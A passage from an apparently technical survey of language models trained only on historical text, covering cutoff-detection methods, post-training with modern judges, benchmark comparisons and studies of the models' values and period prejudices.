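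The result depends somewhat on spelling. Automatic conversion had introduced unusual forms of some characters into the training corpus, so Liu converted the test text to match. Liu added this step after a first round of scoring. Without it, the ratio falls to 1.34.

A model can have a ratio above 1 even without an 1840 cutoff. Liu also tested a small model whose training text included the *Draft History of Qing*. It had the lowest surprisal of any model for the work, but its ratio was still 1.09, the same as that of the model trained on Liu's first, badly dated corpus. Late Qing prose may be harder for models of old Chinese to predict for reasons other than the years missing from their training text, so Liu needed an experiment in which only that text changed.

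### The cutoff series

Liu trained three smaller models with the same design, 294 million parameters each. They differed only in their corpora.

| Corpus | Contents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| To 1644 | The Lüshi-1840 corpus without books labelled Qing | 1.09 |
| To 1840 | The Lüshi-1840 corpus | 1.33 |
| Extended | The same corpus plus 2.7% more text from later records | 1.16 |

The added text was 113 books from 1841 to 1911 and court records from the five reigns after 1820. Adding it cut the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16, about halfway to 1.

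Liu also compared the to-1840 and extended models without a modern reference. Their surprisal differed by no more than 2% in any decade from the 1360s to the 1810s. From the 1820s, when the added records begin, the to-1840 model was 7% worse, and from the 1840s it was 10% to 20% worse. A second training run of the to-1840 model stayed within 3% of the first in every decade, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the gap.

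Because of a packing mistake, an early version of the extended corpus left out the records for 1821 to 1861, which allowed another check. For the 1820s through the 1850s, the model trained on this version was 5% to 10% worse than the final extended model. For every other decade, the two were almost identical. This is good evidence that the measure responds to missing sources in the decades they cover.

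The extended model's remaining rise is harder to explain. The added records cover the late period more thinly than the older sources cover earlier years, and the reference model may be especially strong on late Qing history. Liu could not tell these explanations apart.

### What relative surprisal misses

The ratio for the to-1644 model is only 1.09, although its corpus stops almost two centuries earlier than the to-1840 corpus. The model predicts Qing history badly throughout, so its predictions get only slightly worse after 1840. A ratio near 1 can therefore mean that a model's corpus covers both periods or neither.

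A familiar prose style also lowers a model's surprisal. Neither the to-1644 nor the to-1840 model was trained on the later court records, but the to-1644 model was 17% worse on events after 1840. The to-1840 model was trained on earlier Qing official writing, which helped it predict the style even when its training data didn't cover the events.

The curve also doesn't give a cutoff year. For Lüshi-1840 it climbs gradually, passing the modern model's level in the 1820s, because the court chronicles in the corpus end at 1820. Liu measured the share of six-character sequences in the test text that also occur in the training file. It is 17% for events up to 1820, 13% for the 1820s, 9% for the 1840s and 2% to 4% after that. The curve rises as this share falls, and by this measure the boundary is nearer to 1820 than to 1840.

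Models with quite different histories can also produce similar curves. The curve for an early release of SikuGPT, which has no cutoff, begins to rise in the 1820s too.

A change of test text can create a false cutoff. For years before 1645, Liu used a different chronicle, printed in 1873. The surprisal of the model trained on the first corpus jumps at 1644, where that corpus effectively ends. But the *Draft History of Qing* also has some entries for 1616 to 1643, and the model's surprisal on these is already at the higher level. The jump tracks the change of book, so Liu does not count it as evidence of a 1644 cutoff.

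The most serious limitation is that the measure missed contamination Liu knew was there. A small leak barely changes an average over thousands of paragraphs. If leaked text lowered surprisal by 20% on 1% of the later passages, the average would fall by about 0.2%, well within the 95% interval around Liu's ratio, which is about 4% on either side.

Liu's other knowledge test was no more sensitive. It asked models to pick a person's courtesy name, a formal name that educated men took as adults, from four options. Lüshi-1840 was right for 82% of people who died before 1800 and 35% of those born from 1840 onwards. That drop alone does not show that a model has seen no later text, because in the cutoff series the to-1840 and extended models both scored 34% on the later group. The court records added for the extended model seldom give courtesy names, so they did not raise its score.

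The list of reign names that had first alerted Liu to later text was the only one of Liu's probes to reveal the late Qing text in the first corpus. Given this list, the model trained on that corpus ranked the first character of the next reign name as the most likely continuation, while Lüshi-1840 ranked it 203rd. Such prompts work only when the tester correctly guesses what later material has leaked into the corpus.

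### Estimating a cutoff from verb tense

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, estimate a base model's cutoff from grammar. They give the model the words "In 1960 there" and compare the probabilities of "was" and "were" with those of "is", "are" and "will". They repeat this for each year from 1950 to 2050. The estimate is the first year for which the past tense is less probable than the present and future forms together.

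Across 13 modern base models, the verb-tense estimates were off by an average of 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method from *Dated Data*. For OLMo2-7B, whose training data ends in December 2023, the verb-tense estimate was 2024 and the perplexity estimate was September 2018. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average verb-tense error to 0.75 years, but moved the estimate for OLMo2-7B to January 2029.

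Asking for the current year works much less well on a base model. Before post-training, two OLMo2 models gave average answers between 2011 and 2016. After post-training, they answered 2023, the most common year in the post-training data. The date a conversational model gives may therefore come from its post-training rather than from the old text.

Verb tense is also hard to change by instruction. When the researchers told models that it was some other year, the year the models stated changed to match in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by their verb tense changed to match in only 1.7%. Tense is therefore a useful way to check whether a model has only been told to act as if it were 1930.

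None of the 13 models is vintage. The method could be tried on talkie-1930 or TypewriterLM with an earlier range of years, but not on Lüshi-1840, because Chinese verbs have no tense. The method might detect even a small leak of later text. Books from before 1931 seldom discuss the year 1950, so a few leaked volumes could supply most of a corpus's sentences that begin with "In 1950 there were".

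## Teaching the model to converse without modern examples

Most people who use a vintage model want to ask it questions, but a base model only continues text. To make a base model answer questions, developers of modern chatbots fine-tune it on pairs of instructions and good responses, then train it further on judgements of its own answers. The pairs and judgements usually come from living people or current language models, so they can reflect knowledge of events after 1930.

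Levine and colleagues decided against ready-made pairs of prompts and answers for talkie-1930 because these would bring in later facts, modern style and modern expectations of a chat assistant. The expectations are probably the hardest to filter out. An answer explaining how to boil an egg can avoid mentioning anything from after 1930 and still teach the model to answer like a chatbot from the 2020s, if it begins by praising the question, sets out numbered steps and ends with an offer of further help.

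Developers have found the conversations in old books hard to use for training. Venturella first tried to train Mr. Chatterbox on plays by Oscar Wilde and George Bernard Shaw, but they yielded too few dialogue pairs. He then extracted dialogue from his Victorian books, with poor results. Finally, he had two modern models, Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, write the conversations. Willison thinks this weakens the original claim that the model had no training inputs from after 1899.

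### How talkie learned to converse

Levine and colleagues began with regularly structured old books, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopedias and collections of poems and fables. They included *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* (1859) and a 1914 book of practical formulas. Such books are easy to turn into pairs of requests and answers. A recipe's heading, for example, can become the request and the recipe the answer. Fine-tuning on these pairs teaches the model to follow a question with an answer, and the answers are period text.

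The second stage was online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons between its own answers. Levine and colleagues generated prompts that asked talkie to summarise documents, answer direct questions or continue a conversation. Talkie wrote answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them. In its standard form, DPO takes a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$ to the same prompt $x$, and adjusts the parameters to reduce

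$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The quantity falls when the better answer becomes more probable than it was under $\pi_0$ and the worse answer becomes less probable. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the copy. "Online" means that the answers come from the model as it trains, not from a collection made beforehand.

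On prompts held back from training, talkie's average rating for instruction-following rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave these ratings and was also the judge used in training, so it is unclear how much improvement another judge would see.

For the last stage, Claude Opus 4.6 held long conversations with talkie. Levine and colleagues discarded the poorer ones and fine-tuned talkie on the rest to smooth out remaining faults in its conversation. In their announcement, they describe the result as made "without relying on modern chat transcripts or instruction-tuning data". They used no ready-made data of this kind, but Claude, a 2026 model, wrote one side of each conversation.

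### What a judge passes on

In the DPO stage, Claude writes none of the answers, so it can't teach talkie a fact that talkie never produces. It can change talkie's manner a great deal, though. Suppose that answers come in two styles, A and B, and that the judge prefers A with probability $q$ when the answers are otherwise equally good. If training continues until the DPO loss can fall no further, the odds of style A become

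$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\frac{P_0(A)}{P_0(B)}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $P_0$ is the probability before this stage. Say the model starts by writing lists 10% of the time, and the judge prefers a list to prose in 70% of comparisons. With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, the odds of a list go from 1 to 9 up to about 530 to 1. A mild preference in the judge has become a near-universal habit in the model. Real training normally stops well before this point, and these numbers are invented, but something of the kind seems to have happened to talkie. As an example of the anachronism that they admit this feedback causes, Levine and colleagues say that an earlier version with 7 billion parameters came out of this stage "speaking in listicles", the numbered-list articles common on the web.

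A judge can also amplify existing leakage. Suppose talkie answers a question about 1936 twice, and one answer draws on leaked text and correctly names Roosevelt. A judge whose training data includes the right answer may well prefer it, and DPO then makes such answers more common. A modern judge might also favour an answer that agrees with later physics over one that gives the standard view of the period. Claude's task was to rate how well talkie followed instructions, which should limit this effect, but Levine and colleagues report no test of it.

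They hope eventually to use vintage base models as judges, so that no modern model takes part. This would remove the modern preferences, but it isn't obvious that a model of talkie's ability can tell a good answer from a bad one, which is presumably why they want to wait for larger models.

### Lexical grounding

Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern language out of TypewriterLM's training answers by restricting the words. Their rule, lexical grounding, applies to an answer $y$ based on a passage $p$ from a document in their pre-1913 collection. If $V(p)$ is the set of words in the passage and $A$ is a short list of function words, such as "the", "thou", pronouns and conjunctions, then

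$$\text{accept } y \text{ only if every word of } y \text{ is in } V(p)\cup A.$$

Any number in the answer must also appear in the passage. A program discards any answer that breaks the rule. It allows some changes to word endings and repairs OCR damage, such as words split across a page break, as long as it can derive the repaired word from the passage.

In an invented example, the passage reads "To remove ink from linen, wet the spot with milk and rub it with salt." The answer "Wet the linen with milk, and rub the spot with salt" passes. "Rub the stain with salt" fails because "stain" is not in the passage. But "Wet the spot with salt and rub it with milk" also passes, although it gets the recipe wrong. The rule guarantees old vocabulary but doesn't check meaning or word order. It also doesn't help if the passage comes from a misdated volume.

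Luo and colleagues used this rule to build two datasets. The first, History-LIMA, follows earlier work showing that a small, carefully chosen set of examples can teach a model to converse. A language model ranked the candidate answers by quality and by whether they made sense without the passage, and the researchers kept the best 1,000. Claude Opus then wrote an instruction to fit each answer, and human reviewers checked the instructions for later knowledge. The researchers also added 30 longer dialogues. Half came from catechisms and from writers such as Lucian and Dickens, and the other half came from parliamentary debates of 1853 to 1864, with the original speeches as the model's replies.

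The second dataset, History-SelfInstruct, reduces Claude's role by having a vintage model write the instructions:

1. Take the 1,000 History-LIMA pairs and reverse them, so that the answer comes first and the instruction second.
2. Fine-tune the TypewriterLM base model on the reversed pairs, so that it learns to write an instruction for any given answer.
3. Run it on a large collection of lexically grounded answers, and keep the pairs that a language-model judge finds coherent.

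This produced 287,860 pairs. The method is close to Evans's suggestion of using a vintage model to write training text for another one. Some modern influence remains, though less than in talkie's case, because the vintage model learned to write instructions from Claude's thousand examples and a language-model judge selected which pairs to keep.

Training examples affect how a model answers even when all of them are old. Luo and colleagues asked the version trained on History-LIMA what various words meant. It began one definition, "Gear is a noun; and, as such, applies only to the things used", and defined "fellow" with almost the same formula. English speakers of 1913 did not generally talk like this. The model may have picked up the formula from a few grammar-book examples, since training went over the 1,030 examples fifteen times.

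### What the restriction costs

The closest comparison is GPT-1900, which Luo and colleagues say was trained to converse on answers that a modern model wrote freely. The model card *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* describes a related version, fine-tuned on 32,489 conversation pairs after a filter had removed strong opinions, political positions and "period-inappropriate moral judgments". This version was also pretrained further on physics texts from before 1905, so its cutoff is up to five years later than the name suggests. Michael Hla made it as the starting point for physics models trained by reward.

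Luo and colleagues first used AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares two models' answers to the same prompt. A language model removed prompts that required knowledge from after the period, leaving 376 of 805. GPT-4o-mini judged each pair of answers in both orders, because judge models tend to favour the answer in a particular position. Against GPT-1900, TypewriterLM won 46.5% of comparisons when trained on History-LIMA and 42.0% when trained on History-SelfInstruct.

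With 376 prompts, the margin of error is about plus or minus five points, so the first result is compatible with a tie, while the second is a small but real loss. Luo and colleagues call both versions competitive, but TypewriterLM has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-1900, so one would have expected it to win. However, a modern judge may favour GPT-1900's answers because GPT-1900 was trained to write them using a modern model. The two models also differ in training text, so the comparison can't isolate how much lexical grounding hurts performance.

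IFEval avoids the problem of the judge's preferences because a program can check whether the model followed each instruction, such as to write at least a certain number of words. After similar filtering, 263 of its 541 prompts remained. Luo and colleagues used four measures, scoring whole prompts and single instructions with both strict and more forgiving matching.

| TypewriterLM trained on | Compared with GPT-1900 | Compared with talkie-1930 |
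|---|---|---|
| History-LIMA | no significant difference on any measure | significantly worse on all four |
| History-SelfInstruct | no significant difference on any measure | significantly different only on single instructions, strict matching |

These results suggest that a thousand examples are too few to match talkie at following exact instructions, and that a larger set of lexically grounded answers closes much of the gap. They don't show that the models are equal, because a test with 263 prompts could easily miss a real difference of five points. Talkie's remaining advantage may have little to do with Claude, since talkie is nearly twice TypewriterLM's size.

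Ranke-4B may come closer to using no modern material, but its makers have published less about their method. In Broadstreet, they say they fine-tune it only on texts available before each cutoff, and promise to document the full method later. They do not say whether a modern model selected or arranged those texts, as modern models did for TypewriterLM.

### When to use the base model

Researchers should normally measure probabilities with the base model, because post-training changes them by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues report the average surprisal, in bits per byte, of event descriptions from before each model's cutoff.

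| Model | Base | Conversational | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 1.138 | 1.320 | +16% |
| GPT-1900 | 1.455 | 1.541 | +6% |
| TypewriterLM, History-LIMA | 1.235 | 1.958 | +59% |
| TypewriterLM, History-SelfInstruct | 1.235 | 1.227 | −1% |

Luo and colleagues kept History-LIMA small partly so that the model would stay close to the language of its pretraining text. On this measure, the model moved much further than the version trained on nearly 300 times as many examples, probably because its training repeated the few examples so often. The event descriptions are in modern English, so results for period prose could differ.

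Studying attitudes also requires the base model. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks...* reports that the conversational talkie, asked about a second world war, thought it unlikely. It then listed possible flashpoints and concluded that peace depended on a "multitude of factors, none of which can safely be neglected". A newspaper editor of 1930 could have written this, but today's chatbots also give this sort of balanced answer. We can't tell from the conversational model alone whether the caution came from the newspapers or from Claude. The difficulty is more obvious with GPT-1900, where a lack of political opinions in the filtered version would reflect the filter rather than the attitudes of 1900.

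The same problem arises when researchers look for behaviour that all language models share. If talkie hedges or flatters like a web-trained chatbot, it may have picked this up from Claude during post-training. Comparing base models rules out this explanation, because they haven't been post-trained.

Conversational versions are more useful for finding out what a model knows, because a base model often fails to produce facts it has learned, as the event-recall test showed. They also suit tasks whose answers a researcher can check, if post-training could not have supplied those answers. Failures are harder to interpret. When Willison asked talkie for an SVG (a modern file format for drawings) of a pelican riding a bicycle, it replied that one "was generated in 1860" and described the bird's posture. The model had learned to answer like a reference book, so the reply doesn't show whether it understood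 the request.

Researchers can check an important finding by repeating the test on the base model, with the prompt written like a printed list of questions and answers for the model to continue. TypewriterLM allows a further check because its two conversational versions share a base model. If only one version gives a particular answer, the conversational examples used to train it probably influenced that answer.

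## What changes when only the training text changes

A behavior that all modern language models share might come from learning to predict human language of any sort. But Levine and colleagues point out that it might also come from something peculiar to the web, which all of these models learn from directly or indirectly. Testing another web-trained model can't show which explanation is right.

If talkie-1930 has a habit that people noticed in web-trained models, then web text isn't needed to produce it. If talkie lacks the habit, the reason may be its old training text, or it may be that talkie is smaller than the models in which people noticed the habit. Telling these explanations apart requires a web-trained model of the same size as talkie. If that model has the habit, the training text probably made the difference. If it also lacks the habit, size or amount of training is the likelier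 explanation.

### Talkie's modern twin

Levine and colleagues trained talkie's modern twin on FineWeb, a large public collection of cleaned web pages. Because the twin matches talkie in architecture and training compute, it must also have processed about as many tokens.

The comparison is between scanned print from before 1931 and the web as a whole, so the two sets of text differ in more than period. Somebody paid to print nearly everything in talkie's corpus, while a web collection has far more casual writing, advertising and technical help. Talkie's text is also full of OCR errors. A garbled word usually breaks into more tokens than a clean one, so the same number of tokens contains less readable text. The web also includes many old books and newspapers, so the twin has some old text in its training data too.

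Levine and colleagues found that the two models performed similarly on tests of language understanding and numeracy, but that talkie did clearly worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions about things that nobody knew in 1930 roughly halved that gap.

An invented example shows what a halved gap can mean. Suppose talkie trails by 10 points over all the questions, a fifth of the questions are anachronistic, and talkie trails by 5 points on the rest. If $g$ is the gap on the anachronistic questions, then

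$$0.2\,g+0.8\times5=10,\qquad g=30.$$

A minority of impossible questions can account for half of the gap. The other half comes from questions that a well-informed person could have answered in 1930, so the cutoff date alone doesn't explain it. Levine and colleagues suspect poor OCR and the mix of subjects in the old corpus, and both are plausible. A model trained on plenty of case law and few science lessons will learn little science, whatever the cutoff date.

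The similar scores on language and numeracy are the more interesting result because they suggest that a model can learn these abilities from quite different text, even badly transcribed text. But Levine and colleagues plot accuracy against training compute and don't give exact scores, so we can't tell how close they are. They also gave pairs of vintage and modern models a programming test, and the vintage models did far worse.

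### TypewriterLM on standard tests

Luo and colleagues compared TypewriterLM with other vintage models and with two modern ones, GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-4B. GPT-2 XL is the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, and Qwen3-4B is a small 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. All of these models differ from TypewriterLM in size and training as well as in text, so the comparison shows how capable TypewriterLM is but not why.

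The comparison uses two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. ARC consists of school science questions, 2,376 in its easy set and 1,172 in its challenge set. Each HellaSwag question describes an everyday situation, and the model must choose the most sensible of four continuations. Guessing gets about 25% on either benchmark. The table gives accuracy in per cent for base models, except that TimeCapsuleLLM and Mr. Chatterbox appear in their released versions.

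| Model | Parameters | ARC, easy | ARC, challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34B | 33.9 | 22.9 | 28.2 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.22B | 30.3 | 22.0 | 25.9 |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29B | 36.7 | 23.9 | 32.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24B | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| talkie-1930 | 13B | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55B | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

Luo and colleagues note that TypewriterLM matches GPT-2 XL on the challenge set, and take this as a sign of "nontrivial reasoning capability". That seems too generous, because TypewriterLM got about 327 of the 1,172 questions right and random guessing would get about 293. GPT-2 XL did hardly any better, so the two models score about the same mainly because the questions are too hard for both. The easy set separates the models better, and on it TypewriterLM scores 7.5 points below a modern model with about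 a fifth as many parameters.

Talkie has more than eight times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL and beats it on both parts of ARC, but only about equals it on HellaSwag. The HellaSwag result is in slight tension with the finding that talkie and its twin understand language about equally well, but doesn't contradict it, because Luo and colleagues did not test the twin. HellaSwag's situations come from the modern web, so both the subjects and the wording are unfamiliar to a vintage model.

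### Topic against style

Luo and colleagues tried to separate these two handicaps. They first used keywords to remove HellaSwag items that depended on knowledge or customs from after 1800. This left 5,362 of the 10,042 items, on fairly timeless activities such as cooking, fishing and looking after animals. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 move items into an older setting and rewrite them in old-fashioned prose, while keeping the subject and difficulty. For example, "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". This produced 2,048 rewritten items.

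| Model | Original | Filtered by topic | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 36.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| GPT-1900 | 32.3 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| talkie-1930 | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.8 | 48.2 | 41.2 |

Filtering by topic made almost no difference. The only statistically significant change was a 1.4-point gain for talkie. Removing anachronistic questions made a much larger difference in the comparison between talkie and its twin, probably because those were questions of fact. Someone who has never heard of penicillin can't name its discoverer, for example, but can still work out what a cook is likely to do next.

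After Claude rewrote the items, TypewriterLM and GPT-1900 each gained nearly four points, while GPT-2 XL lost seven and Qwen3-4B lost twelve. These opposite shifts are good evidence that familiar prose helps, because all the models should have moved in the same direction if Claude had only made the items easier or harder.

Rewriting the benchmark's modern wording cut Qwen3-4B's lead over TypewriterLM from 30 points to 14. About three quarters of that change came from Qwen3-4B doing worse and the rest from TypewriterLM doing better, so the modern wording had understated TypewriterLM's ability, but not by much. Talkie's gain from the rewriting was too small to be significant, perhaps because its corpus runs to 1930 and its usual prose is closer to ours. On the rewritten items, Talkie scored within two points of Qwen3-4B.

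There are several reasons not to take the exact sizes of these effects too seriously:

- A modern model wrote the rewritten items, so they are in Claude's idea of old prose. Real prose of the period might help the vintage models more, or hurt the modern ones more.
- Moving a scene to the hearth changes what happens in it as well as how it is worded. The test therefore measures style and setting together.
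- The filtered scores cover 5,362 items and the rewritten scores only 2,048 of them. Luo and colleagues did compare the same 2,048 items before and after rewriting when they tested for significance, but the percentages in the table don't make that comparison.

A better test could use real passages from old household manuals, with the printed next sentence as the right answer and a vintage model's continuations as the wrong ones, so that no modern model would need to write any of the test.

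### Separating the period from the scanning

Nobody has yet shown how much of the gap between talkie and its twin comes from bad transcription. In Levine and colleagues' OCR experiment, errors made training much less effective, but the experiment compared transcriptions of the same old texts and did not include web text.

One way to find out would be to damage the modern text. A researcher could compare OCR copies of old books with human transcriptions of the same books, record which mistakes occur and how often, and then introduce the same mistakes into FineWeb. A third model, trained on this noisy web text with the same architecture and compute, would split the gap into two parts. If $A$ stands for accuracy on questions that were answerable in 1930, then

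$$A_{\text{web}}-A_{\text{old}}=(A_{\text{web}}-A_{\text{noisy web}})+(A_{\text{noisy web}}-A_{\text{old}}).$$

If the clean web model scored 60%, the noisy one 56% and the vintage one 50%, transcription errors would account for four points of the ten-point gap between the clean and vintage models, and differences in period, subjects and genres would account for the other six.

The errors would have to be realistic, and replacing random letters is not enough because OCR mistakes come in clusters. In Kocur's sample of Polish text, about half the passages were nearly clean and the rest were beyond repair. A model can probably learn a good deal from the clean half of such a corpus, whereas the same number of errors spread evenly would damage every passage.

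Matching the genres could split the six remaining points further. People still publish newspapers, patents and court judgments, so a researcher could train one model on those from before 1931 and another on recent ones, in the same proportions and with the same errors added. Any remaining gap would be much closer to an effect of the period itself. Training each model more than once would also help, since scores vary between runs on identical text.

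A full set of such models at talkie's size would be expensive, but small ones might be enough to estimate how much OCR errors reduce a model's ability. Liu's cutoff series, in which three small Chinese models differ only in their training text, shows that the general approach works, although Liu used it to test for a cutoff, not ability.

### Five periods, one recipe

Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, came closer to varying only the period. They trained small models on books from five consecutive periods between 1750 and 1940, using the same recipe and 10 million tokens for each period, and repeated each run three times from different random starting points. All the books came from Project Gutenberg, whose texts are fairly clean, so OCR errors should matter much less than in the comparison between talkie and its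 twin. The mix of genres may still have changed between periods.

The researchers tested grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark made of pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing gets 50%. To rule out unfamiliar words as a cause of failure, they used only sentences in which every word appeared at least twice in the training text of each of the five models.

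| Training period | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1750–1820 | 0.70 |
| 1820–1850 | 0.71 |
| 1850–1880 | 0.73 |
| 1880–1910 | 0.74 |
| 1910–1940 | 0.74 |

Scores differed by no more than about 0.01 between repeated runs, so the rise is probably real. Since the test sentences are in modern English, it most likely reflects changes in grammar and style. The effect is small, though. An existing model trained with the same recipe on the general mix of text it was designed for also scores 0.74. At this scale, models learn modern English grammar about as well from books from around 1900 as from that mix, which fits what Levine and colleagues found for language understanding with much larger models.

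The models differ more clearly in vocabulary. Each one predicts text from its own period best and does steadily worse on text written further before or after it. For example, the models trained on text from the railway age are much better at predicting the word "station" in a sentence about a man who talked to somebody "in the station at Fort Wayne".

Fittschen and colleagues also checked whether the models knew meanings that words acquired only later. They took example sentences from the *Oxford English Dictionary* in which the word in question comes at or near the end, and counted an answer as correct if the word was among a model's 100 most probable completions. Better models guess more words of every kind, so the researchers divided accuracy on later meanings by accuracy on earlier ones:

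$$\text{normalised leakage}=\frac{\text{accuracy on meanings from after the period}}{\text{accuracy on meanings from before its end}}.$$

For comparison, they fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a modern model, on the same five sets of books. The fine-tuned models did better overall but had consistently higher leakage. The one fine-tuned on books from 1750 to 1820 gave "pound", in a car-related sense, as its most probable answer, while the model trained from scratch on those books gave it a very low probability.

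But both models ranked "silver" highly in a sentence about medals, a usage that had not yet appeared. The word "gold" in the same sentence provided enough context. A vintage model can therefore use a word in a later sense even if that sense does not appear in its training text. This study covers language, though, and doesn't show whether the five models also differ in their values or in how they present themselves.

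### How talkie describes itself

Levine and colleagues hope that vintage models will also show where the personas and dispositions of language models come from. There is little evidence so far, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of talkie and its twin on values, flattery, deception or similar traits. The released twin is only a base model, so researchers can't interview it as they do the conversational talkie.

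In *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen described testing talkie before its release. He asked 100 copies of the conversational model what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. One answer named James Buchanan as the current president and Abraham Lincoln as his expected successor. Breen also asked 70 copies for their profession, age and place of residence. The answers overwhelmingly described men, surprisingly often living in London, with occupations such as physician, journalist, gentleman and compositor.

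These are roughly the people who wrote for print in the nineteenth century, so the pretraining text is one obvious source. Breen thinks post-training had a strong influence too, since it used etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides that reflect polite Victorian society. That would help explain why the median is seventy years before the cutoff. He can't separate the two influences with his data, because everything he tested had the same post-training.

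Breen suggests an experiment that could show whether a model's self-description comes from post-training or from the pretraining corpus. A researcher could post-train copies of the same base model on different old texts, such as criminal trials, books of herbal remedies or railway incident reports. If the copy trained on trials began to describe itself as a servant or a pickpocket, post-training would be the cause. If all the copies still described themselves as gentlemen in London, the pretraining corpus would be the better explanation.

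### Values and prejudices

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared the moral judgements of talkie and GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model. They turned twelve questions from long-running opinion surveys into sentences with gaps. A 1936 question asked about married women who earn money although their husbands could support them. It became a sentence about such a woman taking a paid job, with one gap for a verdict and another, after "because", for a reason. The models gave opposite judgements on ten of the twelve questions.

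The researchers chose the twelve questions from about 420 candidates, looking for issues on which a comparison across the century would make sense, so the result doesn't imply that the models would disagree on five sixths of all moral questions. They also sampled several answers from each model and kept one coherent answer per question, preferring the position the model took most often. A model that condemned something in 55% of its answers would therefore look the same as one that always condemned it.

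We also cannot attribute the disagreements to the old text alone, because GPT-5.5 is far more capable than talkie and went through quite different post-training. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that no available model differs from a vintage model only in its cutoff. The modern twin would still be a much closer match than GPT-5.5, and its lack of post-training should not be a serious obstacle, because a base model can complete sentences without it. A simple next step would be to give both base models the twelve sentences many times and report how often each verdict came up.

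They mainly wanted to see how talking to such a model affects people. They recruited 240 adults in the United States and Britain, who chatted with one of the two models and tried to predict its moral verdicts. Before and after, participants rated how much people a hundred years ago valued being kind, honest and good, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who talked to talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who talked to GPT-5.5.

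Yakura and colleagues regard this as a correction, because surveys suggest that people wrongly believe morals have declined. But participants lowered their opinion of real people after talking to a model trained on what some of those people published. The researchers acknowledge that conversations with talkie can't establish what the population believed.

*What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, a 2026 conference paper, makes this objection more generally. It argues that historical models reproduce the structure of surviving archives, which depends on who could write, what they wrote and what later generations preserved. The paper proposes a "validity ladder" with separate levels for claims about texts, a period's discourse and whole populations. A model might be good evidence for a claim about texts without supporting one about populations.

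Given a newspaper heading about "the Jewish question in Galicia", both of Kocur's larger Polish models continued with antisemitic columns. The 107-million-parameter model repeated a stereotype from the period press, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The 349-million-parameter model imitated a statistical article with invented statistics. It gave inconsistent figures three lines apart, 700,000 for foreign Jews and 82,000 for the whole province.

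This shows that the models learned a way of writing that existed in the Polish press, but not how common it was, let alone how many Poles agreed with it, because the prompt had already named the topic. When Kocur gave the largest model a neutral opening, "We are informed from Warsaw that", it wrote a birth notice. Liu likewise warns that Lüshi-1840 reproduces its sources' outlook on gender, ethnicity and social rank.

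Kocur argues that suppressing such output would make the models less useful to historians. That seems right for a research model, but a vintage model that expresses a prejudice may only be predicting the next sentence of a newspaper. To find out whether the model has anything like a stable attitude, a researcher would have to vary the prompt, the genre and the supposed writer, and check whether the prejudice persists.

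### A style that language models share

One recent result hints that a style common to language models doesn't come from the web. In the Chronologic study, Underwood and colleagues also scored how closely each model's prose resembled human writing, and found some of this style in every model. Talkie's base version scored 32.6 and its conversational version 32.1, compared with 27.4 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 24.0 for Kimi K3 and 5.4 for Qwen 2.5 72B.

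Talkie therefore sounds more human than these modern models, but only slightly more than the newer two. Its base version scores no better than its conversational one, so the practice conversations with Claude can't be the main reason it falls short. Some of the machine-like quality may come from how language models generate text, whatever they were trained on. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because talkie's less coherent passages may also lower its score.

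### Admitting ignorance

Modern chatbots sometimes reply that they don't know. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, asked whether a model would learn to do this from old text alone. They trained a 318-million-parameter model on Classical Chinese, without post-training. They selected the text by language rather than date, so the model isn't strictly vintage, but its corpus contains no modern conversation.

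Researchers wrote 92 openings of historical passages for each of three groups and measured the model's perplexity, which is higher when the text is less expected.

| Group | Example | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Real | A Han general marches out of Longxi | 31.3 |
| Invented | A Tang emperor orders the conquest of the Arab Empire | 74.7 |
| Partly invented | The poet Su Shi passes his examination and presents the art of flying | 132.8 |

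The model's perplexity was 2.39 times as high on invented events as on real ones, and 4.24 times as high on partly invented events. But it continued the invented and partly invented events just as smoothly. Given an opening in which the admiral Zheng He brought home the art of flying, the model wrote that the emperor had it tested in the palace gardens, rewarded the admiral and ordered ten flying boats.

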